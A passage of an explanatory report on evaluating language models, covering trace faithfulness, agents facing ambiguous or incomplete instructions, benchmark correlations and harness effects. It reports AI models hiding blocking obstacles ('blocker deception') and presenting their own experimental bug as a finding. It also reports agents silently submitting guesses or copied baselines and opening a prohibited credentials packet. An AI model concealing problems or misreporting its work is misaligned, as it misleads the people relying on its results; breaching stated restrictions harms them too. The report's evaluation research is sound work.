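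Li and colleagues then tested whether instructions could improve models' reasoning. For each problem type, they mapped which elements tended to follow each other and extracted a seven-element pattern associated with success. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn this pattern into written guidance, which they placed before the problem. In the guidance for dilemmas, the first step is to identify the conflicting values, the people affected and the uncertainties. The next steps are to generate options and choose an approach, and the last is to check whether the resolution is consistent.

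The experiment tested 15 models on 50 problems of each type. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The intermediate averages and the averages that exclude dilemmas are calculated from the published results.

| Models | Well-structured | Intermediate | Ill-structured | Ill-structured, without dilemmas | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.9 | +2.9 | +9.7 | +5.2 | +5.3 |
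| Middle five | +4.7 | −3.2 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| Weakest five | −2.7 | −6.8 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −3.6 |

With guidance, the strongest models gained 9.7 points on ill-structured problems, which suggests that they can reason better about these problems than they normally do. But much of that gain came from dilemmas, where scores rose 18.8 points. When dilemmas are excluded, guidance helped these models slightly less on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones.

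The grading is also least secure for dilemmas. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the reference answers here too, as it did in the first version, the same model wrote both the guidance and the reference answers. The guidance might then make a response more like Claude's without making it wiser. The dilemma prompt was also the longest, at 1,215 words compared with 344 for story problems. Since the experiment compares guidance only with no guidance, any long, careful instructions might have helped.

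As a group, the weaker models lost accuracy overall but not on ill-structured problems, though individual results varied widely. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B gained 21 points on ill-structured problems and lost 23 on well-structured ones, while DeepScaleR lost accuracy on both. The researchers think that following a detailed plan while solving a problem is too demanding for some models. The prompts also required the final answer in a fixed JSON format (a standard way of structuring data), which could have caused some of the losses.

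The experiment's history is another reason for caution. The first version reported relative improvements of up to 66.7 percent, with the highest figure coming from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on diagnosis problems. Li and colleagues then gave a maximum of 26.7 percent in their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In the later revision, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 4 points on diagnosis problems. Every model also scored zero on design problems with the original guidance, and the researchers left those results out of the table.

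Choosing the right elements also seems to matter more on ill-structured problems, where the average association between an element and success was 2.4 times as strong as on well-structured ones. But these figures combine models of very different ability. DeepSeek-R1 and the 1.5-billion-parameter models are about 80 points apart on ill-structured problems and about 40 on well-structured ones, so any element that strong models use more often will look more useful on ill-structured problems, whether or not it causes success.

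### How much a trace reveals

Labels for traces are less reliable than scores on a test with an answer key. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), researchers labeled 34 traces from a reasoning model and 34 from a matched model without reasoning training. Agreement between the researchers was low, with a kappa of 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other. A revised scheme raised these figures to 0.48 and 0.19. The researchers used different labels from the 28 elements, but deciding whether a paragraph shows "self-awareness" is probably not much easier. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) covers more than 400,000 sentences from 15 models, but they are all about mathematics, so it provides no direct evidence about ill-structured problems.

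The choice of models also limits what the study can show. Half of the 16 text models are DeepSeek-R1 or descend from it, so their traces may be written in similar ways. All 16 are open models from 2025 or earlier. The researchers left out commercial models because companies usually publish only summaries of their traces. Final answers can't replace full traces because they contain a different mix of steps. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), evaluation made up 18.8 percent of the steps in traces but only 5.4 percent in the final output.

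A trace may not show the computation that produced the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when nine open models internally settled on an answer and compared that with when their traces stated it. The timing often differed, most commonly because a model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't reliably fix this. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that RLVR can raise accuracy without making the answer depend more on the written reasoning, because models can solve many of the training tasks without it.

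*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well. In a long calculation, for example, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later. It may not need any written reasoning to give advice about a friend who is slow to text back. If so, traces would be least informative on ill-structured problems, and a check missing from the trace could mean either that the model didn't check or that it didn't write the check down.

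Researchers can test this by changing a trace and seeing whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence also report whether they represent the model's decision process. Li and colleagues propose changing individual elements of a trace, for example by reversing the result of a verification step, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. They haven't yet run that experiment, so their results are stronger evidence of how models write about ill-structured problems than of how they solve them.

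## Agents given incomplete instructions

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools to read files, run programs or operate websites. Its actions and finished work are easier to check than a reasoning trace, so tests with agents can show what a model does about a gap in its instructions, regardless of what it writes while reasoning. In trials from 2026, agents often picked one reading of an ambiguous task and submitted finished work without asking whether that reading was right. How often they asked depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the software running the model.

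### Asking or assuming

When a chatbot misreads a question, the person can usually see the mistake and ask again, but an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a table of calendar quarters for a quarterly report, when the person meant fiscal quarters. Every later total and chart would use the wrong dates. The report could still look finished, so the person might not notice.

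Whether to ask depends on how likely the agent's guess is to be right and how much a mistake would cost:

average loss from guessing = (1 − probability that the guess is right) × cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the more likely reading of an instruction has a 0.6 probability of being correct, a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes, and asking a question takes 2 minutes. Guessing wastes 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes on average, so asking is much better. If the probability is 0.98, guessing wastes only 1.2 minutes on average, so guessing is better. The two options are equal at a probability of about 0.967.

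The agent can also guess and state its guess clearly. If this lets the person catch a mistake after 15 minutes instead of 60, the average loss falls from 24 minutes to 6 when the guess has a 0.6 probability of being right. Asking is still better, but stating the guess is useful when nobody is available to answer.

All of this requires the agent to notice that a second reading exists. An agent that doesn't notice it effectively gives its own reading a probability of 1, so it has no reason to ask.

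### Data science with an unclear target

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on data-science tasks that require building a program to make predictions from a table or a set of images. They made 51 tasks ambiguous about what to predict and 61 ambiguous about how the predictions would be scored. Each agent also received the original, complete tasks, and a version of the ambiguous tasks in which it could ask one question before building anything. Another model answered the questions truthfully.

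In one complete task, the agent must forecast hourly bicycle rentals and is told which column to predict, "count". In the ambiguous version, the researchers renamed this column "val_1", added a decoy column called "val_2" and asked only for the "predicted value". The decoy contains the same numbers in a different order, so simple statistics don't reveal which column the person wants. Gemini 3 Flash made the intelligent but incorrect guess that the two columns were rentals by casual and registered riders, which the original data also listed, and predicted their sum.

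The table shows results for the tasks with an unclear target. A score of 0 means no improvement over a simple baseline, and 1 means matching the best known result.

| Model | Complete | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, could ask | Wrong target when ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% |
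| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% |

Choosing between the two columns at random would be wrong half the time, so the last column is weak evidence about how well these models reason. Their main failure was submitting a guess as if it were settled. When the models could ask a single question, they recovered between 60 and 90 percent of the lost score, which shows that most of the loss came from the missing information.

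Some agents noticed the ambiguity. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly mentioned it in its reasoning or code in 64 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42 percent and GPT-5.4 in 30 percent. Yet GPT-5.4 invited the person to correct its choice in only 4 percent of its final summaries, and the other models never did. DeepSeek-R1 similarly noticed a missing number and answered anyway. "Silent" is a slight exaggeration, though, because four of the five models named the target they had chosen in at least half of their summaries, where a careful reader could have caught the mistake.

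### Data science with an unclear score

In the other set of tasks, the target was clear but the scoring rule was missing. For example, an agent had to detect cacti in aerial photographs without knowing whether the scoring rewarded well-ranked probabilities or correct yes-or-no answers. Agents scored between 0.11 and 0.31 on the complete tasks. Without the scoring rule, their scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09, but nearly recovered when the agents could ask questions. Four of the five models never mentioned the missing rule in their reasoning or code.

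Stoisser and colleagues report silent failures in 16 to 62 percent of these ambiguous runs, but the higher figures are misleading because they include submissions with no real attempt at the task, such as a copied baseline or the same prediction for every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro made such submissions in 33 percent of runs whether or not it could ask a question, and GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 49 percent when it couldn't ask and 46 percent when it could. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved much, from 21 to 5 percent, so the missing rule probably wasn't the main cause for most of the models. Agents seriously attempted the wrong objective less often, in 5 to 18 percent of runs, and in at most 3 percent when they could ask.

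### Knowing when to ask

The researchers then compared two prompts. The permissive one told the agent that it could ask one question or write "NONE". The strict one added that it should ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the prompt and data, and that there was a penalty for unnecessary questions. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked a question, and the second is the percentage of complete tasks on which it asked. An ideal agent would score 100 / 0.

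| Model | Unclear target, permissive | Unclear target, strict | Unclear score, permissive | Unclear score, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

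With the permissive prompt, most of the agents asked about nearly everything. On tasks from the target set that had complete instructions, 88 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style preferences. With the strict prompt, several agents almost stopped asking about the missing scoring rule. They may have taken the instruction literally, since an agent can always submit something without knowing how it will be scored.

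Under the strict prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification on 94 percent of the unclear targets and 70 percent of the unclear scoring rules, and it asked no unnecessary questions. Stoisser and colleagues' conclusion that agents can't reliably tell when to ask is therefore too strong for Gemini, but it fits GPT-5.4 better. A few added sentences lowered how often GPT-5.4 asked from 94 to 33 percent for unclear targets and from 100 to 0 percent for unclear scoring rules.

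### Different gaps cause different failures

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of office and computing tasks, such as scheduling meetings, summarizing sales and repairing software. Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the software that assembles what a model sees and carries out its tool calls, for a total of 20,160 runs.

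A run succeeded only if the agent completed the intended task and obeyed all the restrictions in the complete instructions, including any it hadn't seen. The table gives averages in percent.

| Instructions | Completed | Obeyed restrictions | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
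| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Low success rates don't always reflect bad judgement, because nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as failing. For example, one request left out the goal and gave only an input file's name and some restrictions. The intended task was to count the file's lines, which an agent could do only by guessing the goal.

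The zero in the last row is partly a result of the test's design. In one scheduling task, the complete version prohibits opening a validation packet, which contains protected credentials. The version with missing restrictions drops the prohibition, instructs the agent to use any validation material that seems useful, and describes the packet as the "complete validation packet for this task", so an agent that opens it is following its instructions. The ambiguous restrictions are a fairer test because the request still includes a warning against retrieving secret material. Agents still broke the intended restrictions in more than half of those runs and asked a question in only 6 percent.

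Agents used the most tokens when the context was ambiguous, averaging 181,000 compared with 107,000 for complete instructions. This was probably because they spent longer searching and comparing sources.

To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average on the version of the task with complete instructions. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing. It would reach only 3.2 percent when restrictions were missing, because agents rarely ask about a rule when nothing suggests that it exists. The estimate is optimistic, since it assumes a perfect answer and ignores any restrictions the agent broke before asking.

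### How much the model and harness matter

The next table shows each model's success rate in percent. The "Complete" column averages the four harnesses, and the other columns average the six incomplete versions.

| Model | Complete | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw | Incomplete, all harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9 | 26.0 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5 | 19.1 | 15.2 | 26.2 | 17.6 | 19.5 |
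| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5 | 22.7 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 20.6 | 6.9 | 16.2 | 24.3 | 17.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9 | 22.6 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 23.7 |
| All models | 76.5 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 19.7 |

The two GPT models did best with complete instructions and worst with incomplete ones, so a good score on ordinary agent tests is a poor guide to how well a model handles incomplete instructions. Counting their questions as if someone had answered them doesn't change the models' ranking.

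Across the 20 combinations of model and harness, differences between the models' averages account for about 42 percent of the variation in success on incomplete tasks, and differences between the harnesses' averages account for about 12 percent. The other 46 percent comes from particular pairings and some chance. For example, NanoBot is the worst harness on average, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot is the best combination. Choosing the best model and the best harness separately therefore may not produce the best agent.

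The harness mattered more for whether agents asked for clarification. They asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions in NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. Missing information affected success much more than the choice of model or harness did. No combination of model and harness succeeded on more than 31 percent of the tasks with incomplete instructions.

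The 300-second time limit also affects the comparison. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time without finishing in 17.5 percent of incomplete runs, compared with 0.3 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some of V4 Pro's failures may reflect slowness more than poor handling of ambiguity.

### When an answer still helps

A question is usually most useful before the agent has done much work. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit:

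value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work already committed)

If an answer would save 24 minutes at the start, it can save at most 6 minutes once the agent has committed three-quarters of the work. This calculation assumes that the agent can't undo committed work.

The researchers measured the effect of timing by supplying the missing information in 84 incomplete task variants after a model had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions it normally needed with complete instructions. The table shows the share of cases in which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains code repairs.

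| Missing information | Complete from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

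On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early almost eliminated the loss, while learning it after 70 percent of the work didn't help. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more gradually. These patterns come from only 18 and 28 combinations of task and model, so a few different results would change them noticeably.

The results reported by Gulati and colleagues don't support, as a general rule, their abstract's claim that a clarification after the midpoint of a task is worse than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, information about the goal raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 even when it was supplied 90 percent of the way through, probably because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. The clearest harm came from late information about inputs on MCP-Atlas, where success fell from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of about two cases. On a third set of tasks, simulated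 office work, the agents did so badly even with complete instructions that timing made little difference.

The researchers also ran 300 sessions of office tasks with missing information, in which models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which is an odd label because every task lacked some information, although agents could complete some tasks without it. In Ambig-DS, Gemini 3 Flash asked about almost every unclear target when the prompt invited a question, so not asking isn't a fixed trait of the model.

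### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent can be unsure whether it has done a task well or unsure what the person wants. If someone asks for a black leather jacket under $100, the agent may doubt that it has found the best one, and searching more carefully could help. If someone just says "find me a shirt", the agent doesn't know the size or color, which only the person can supply. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that a single confidence score mixes these two kinds of doubt.

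He had agents report two numbers from 0 to 1 at each step: their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. If the uncertainty about the request reached 0.5, the agent had to ask. He tested five models on shopping and simulated household tasks, half of them with details removed, and measured the quality of their decisions with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

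Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete tasks, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68, which is 73 percent higher than with a single confidence score. GPT-5.1's questions were nearly always about incomplete tasks (precision 0.94), but it missed about half of those tasks (recall 0.48). DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about nearly all the incomplete tasks (recall 0.93), but many of its questions were about complete ones (precision 0.59).

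Better questions didn't lead to more success. Across all the tasks, including three sets with nothing removed, average success fell from 28.6 to 27.0 percent. Matsnev attributes the drop to the extra reporting, which took reasoning away from the task in this account, but with about 2,500 runs per method, the 1.6-point drop could also be chance.

GPT-5.1 was also overconfident about its actions with every method and on every set of tasks. An agent that was similarly overconfident about its reading of a request would guess too often. In the earlier example, an agent that believes its reading has a 0.98 probability of being correct will guess. If the true probability is 0.6, it will lose 24 minutes on average, instead of the 2 minutes that a question would take.

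### Obstacles that agents don't report

Even an agent with complete instructions can run into a problem during its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception."

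A missing file is a simpler case than an ambiguous target because the agent only has to report what happened, not work out what the person meant. If it doesn't report the problem, the person may rely on a result that leaves out part of the data. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. As with clarifying questions, the model could evidently do better, but its default behavior wasn't good enough.

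### Why these trials can't identify the cause

These trials can't show whether models do worse with incomplete instructions because they were trained on mathematics and logic, where problems come with everything needed to solve them. Like the audits, the trials compare finished models that differ in many ways, but they don't include the same models from before their reasoning training. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra has the same limitation. People would also do worse without a stated goal, so lower scores on incomplete tasks aren't by themselves evidence of a flaw caused by training.

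A proper test would compare a base model with a copy trained with RLVR on mathematics or logic, using the same harness and prompts on complete and incomplete versions of each task. If the trained copy asked questions less often on the incomplete tasks but solved the complete ones at least as well, the training would be the likely cause. Training another copy with the same method, on tasks where asking a question is sometimes rewarded, would show whether the problem was reinforcement learning itself or the lack of incomplete tasks in the training data.

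The closest existing evidence is the comparison of Tülu 3 before and after RLVR, in which abstention dropped only slightly. But that comparison used single questions, and in long tasks a small change in how often a model asks for clarification could affect many later steps.

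## Using one model across several domains

A hospital or law firm choosing a model mostly sees public benchmark scores, many of them in mathematics and programming. These scores are a good guide to which models are worth trying, but a much worse guide to which of the best few will suit a particular job, or whether any of them can do it without supervision.

### Scores that rise together

Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at other things too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 15 benchmarks. It used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore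 predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

This is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines Epoch AI's data from 41 benchmarks into one score. The index places models and benchmarks on the same scale and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Each benchmark has its own slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models tested on both.

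Benchmarks agree partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates have higher correlations. One covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The invented rankings below include nine models from three generations, and within each generation the best model at mathematics is the worst at law.

| | Oldest three models | Middle three | Newest three |
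|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in mathematics | 9, 8, 7 | 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Rank in law | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

The correlation is still 0.8, which is higher than Epoch's median. But a law firm that chose from the three newest models by mathematics score would get the one that is worst at law. Real rankings are unlikely to be this extreme, but firms choose mainly among recent models, and the correlation among those may be much weaker.

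Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension of general ability accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker dimension separates models that are good at agentic tasks from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. The title refers to "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end.

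One dimension may explain so much because models have a single underlying ability that helps with everything, or because they have many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time, since customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar either way, though Claude's uneven profile is slight evidence for separate abilities. The difference matters to a hospital because, if the abilities are separate, progress in mathematics and coding won't help much with referral letters unless developers also train on something similar.

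Model rankings in mathematics and software engineering differ most clearly from the general ranking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found this pattern across most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for two recent models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the opposite pattern for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That model led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A software company that looked only at the general index would have chosen the weaker of the two at software engineering.

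### Epoch's trials with its own work

Epoch has also tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had about the same context as a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model got one attempt at each task and no human help.

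Epoch graded the results against the criteria it would use for an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Designing the experiment was open-ended, but the mistake also had a simple technical cause, which GPT-6 Astra would have found by looking at the empty responses.

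In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these two newer models roughly tied at the top of the index. On Epoch's hand-graded tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings.

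A 17-point gap is large, but the trials are small. Suppose the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average difference over 11 tasks would then have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the gap would probably be real, but its true size could easily be 5 or 30 points. The tasks also come from a single research organization with particular ideas about what makes a good chart or experiment, and a law firm might rank the models differently.

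No model met the standard on any task, partly because of which tasks Epoch kept. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, models will always look inadequate on the remaining ones.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. A different model came first in Epoch's results, but both results can be right because they cover different work.

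### A high average can hide a failed job

Most of these tests give partial credit, which is useful for comparing models, but an employer often needs to know how many jobs a model finishes acceptably. If a job has ten criteria and a model has an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 35 percent of the time. With a 65 percent chance per criterion, it meets all ten about 1 percent of the time.

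Real criteria aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the job will fail several of them together. But the gap between meeting individual criteria and meeting all of them also appears in practice. In the AA-Briefcase benchmark, models work on projects that would take several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and other files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3 percent of the tasks.

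The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit. A model succeeds on a freelance project, such as an architectural design or a web app, only if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark came out. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, with help from better agent software. Newer models may do better, so a firm that rejected a model a year ago should probably test again.

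### The same model in two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a model has to explore each game, work out its rules, identify the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize runs the test in two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward the notes it selects. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

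| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard, maximum reasoning | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Adapter, high reasoning | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Adapter, reasoning effort set to none | 96.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapter | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes the GPT-6.2 results from ARC Prize. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports the adapter results for GPT-6. Changing the setup added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, far more than raising its reasoning effort within the adapter did. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

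Neither score measures the model's "true" ability. ARC Prize prefers a simple setup because it makes weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer, as OpenAI acknowledges in an article about its own scores, while commercial developers adapt their software to each model. Comparing scores across the two setups is misleading. TNW notes that news outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with an older model's 7.8 percent, although the older model had used the standard setup. The like-for-like figure was 62.7 percent.

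Scores on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks also depend on how the test is run. Anthropic reported 65 percent for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, while Epoch AI measured 55 percent over 16 runs. A model used inside a hospital's records system may get much worse results than the published ones if the system drops earlier messages or limits how long the model can reason. The hospital could find this out only by testing the model inside that system.

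ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to ambiguity because it shows that current models can work out an unstated goal. But its games respond to every move, so a model can test its guesses. If an agent can't find a client's intentions in the files, exploring further won't help, and it has to ask the client.

### Exams and open cases in medicine and law

Medical licensing exam questions supply the relevant facts, so they test medical knowledge and reasoning but not whether a model would detect and request missing information. A patient may leave out the most important fact, such as a child's age or temperature, perhaps without knowing that it matters.

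Training can change a model's scores on exams and on open-ended requests by very different amounts. For example, training on medical rubrics only slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's exam score but roughly halved its score on physicians' criteria for open-ended requests. A hospital that repeated only the exam would have missed a serious decline in the model's advice. Qwen3-4B is a small research model, so commercial models may not show such a large gap, but the example is a good reason to test both kinds of task.

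The evidence on law is more about whether general improvements transfer to legal work than about how models handle missing facts. Tencent's search agent improved on most general tests but barely on difficult legal questions of the kind clients pay law firms to answer.

GDPx is closer to professional practice, but its overall score is of little use to a law firm because 10 of its 11 domains are outside law. It averages about 19 tasks per domain. If each task were scored pass or fail, a domain score near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 11 points, too large to distinguish two similar models. GDPx has no medicine domain, so a hospital would have to rely on the biology tasks, which are a poor substitute for tasks in patient care.

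### Designing a test for one's own work

A firm can build a better test from its own closed cases, because it already knows what happened and which facts mattered. Epoch AI similarly recommends, for any job, choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well a model does them, and repeating the test as models improve.

The test should include complete, incomplete and contradictory versions of the same cases. For example, a law firm might test whether a model can determine if an injured client still has time to sue. One version of the file includes the date of the accident. A second omits it, and a good response asks for the date because the deadline depends on it. A third includes two documents with different dates, and a good response points out the conflict. If the model gets only the first version right, it can calculate deadlines but isn't safe to use on real files. If it asks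 for the date even when the file includes it, lawyers will soon stop reading its questions.

The firm should run this test with the prompt and software it will actually use, because instructions that discourage unnecessary questions can also suppress necessary ones, as happened in the trials with data-science agents.

Results for each type of work need to stay separate, because the average can rise while performance on an important type gets worse. The invented scores below are for a hospital's referral desk before and after a model update.

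| Type of task | Share of the desk's work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0% | 70 | 85 |
| Summarizing notes | 20% | 72 | 80 |
| Assigning billing codes | 20% | 68 | 75 |
| Referrals with missing information | 60% | 80 | 66 |
| *Simple average* | | *72.5* | *76.5* |
| *Average weighted by share of work* | | *76.0* | *70.6* |

The simple average rises by 4 points, and three of the four scores improve. But the score for incomplete referrals falls, and the desk spends most of its time on those, so the update makes its work worse. Weighting the scores by workload reveals the problem here, but it wouldn't if incomplete referrals were rare. Mistakes on them could still do the most harm, so the hospital should require a minimum score for them regardless of gains elsewhere.

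The comparison also needs enough cases to detect the drop. With 20 incomplete referrals in each test, the fall from 80 to 66 percent would have a standard error of about 14 points, as large as the fall itself. With 100, the standard error would be about 6 points. Using the same referrals in both tests would also help, because staff could see which ones the new version got wrong.

An update can cause this kind of drop even if nobody trained the model on anything related to referrals. In Hu and colleagues' audit, one model lost most of its score on legal questions after training on coding problems. The order of training can also change how well a model does in each subject. Customers usually don't know what went into an update, so they should repeat their tests whenever the model changes. They should also repeat them after changes to the prompt or the surrounding software.

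### One general model or several specialists

An organization with several kinds of work could use one general model for everything or send each request to a specialized model. Specialized models may score higher in their own subjects, but they require a routing step, which will sometimes pick the wrong model.

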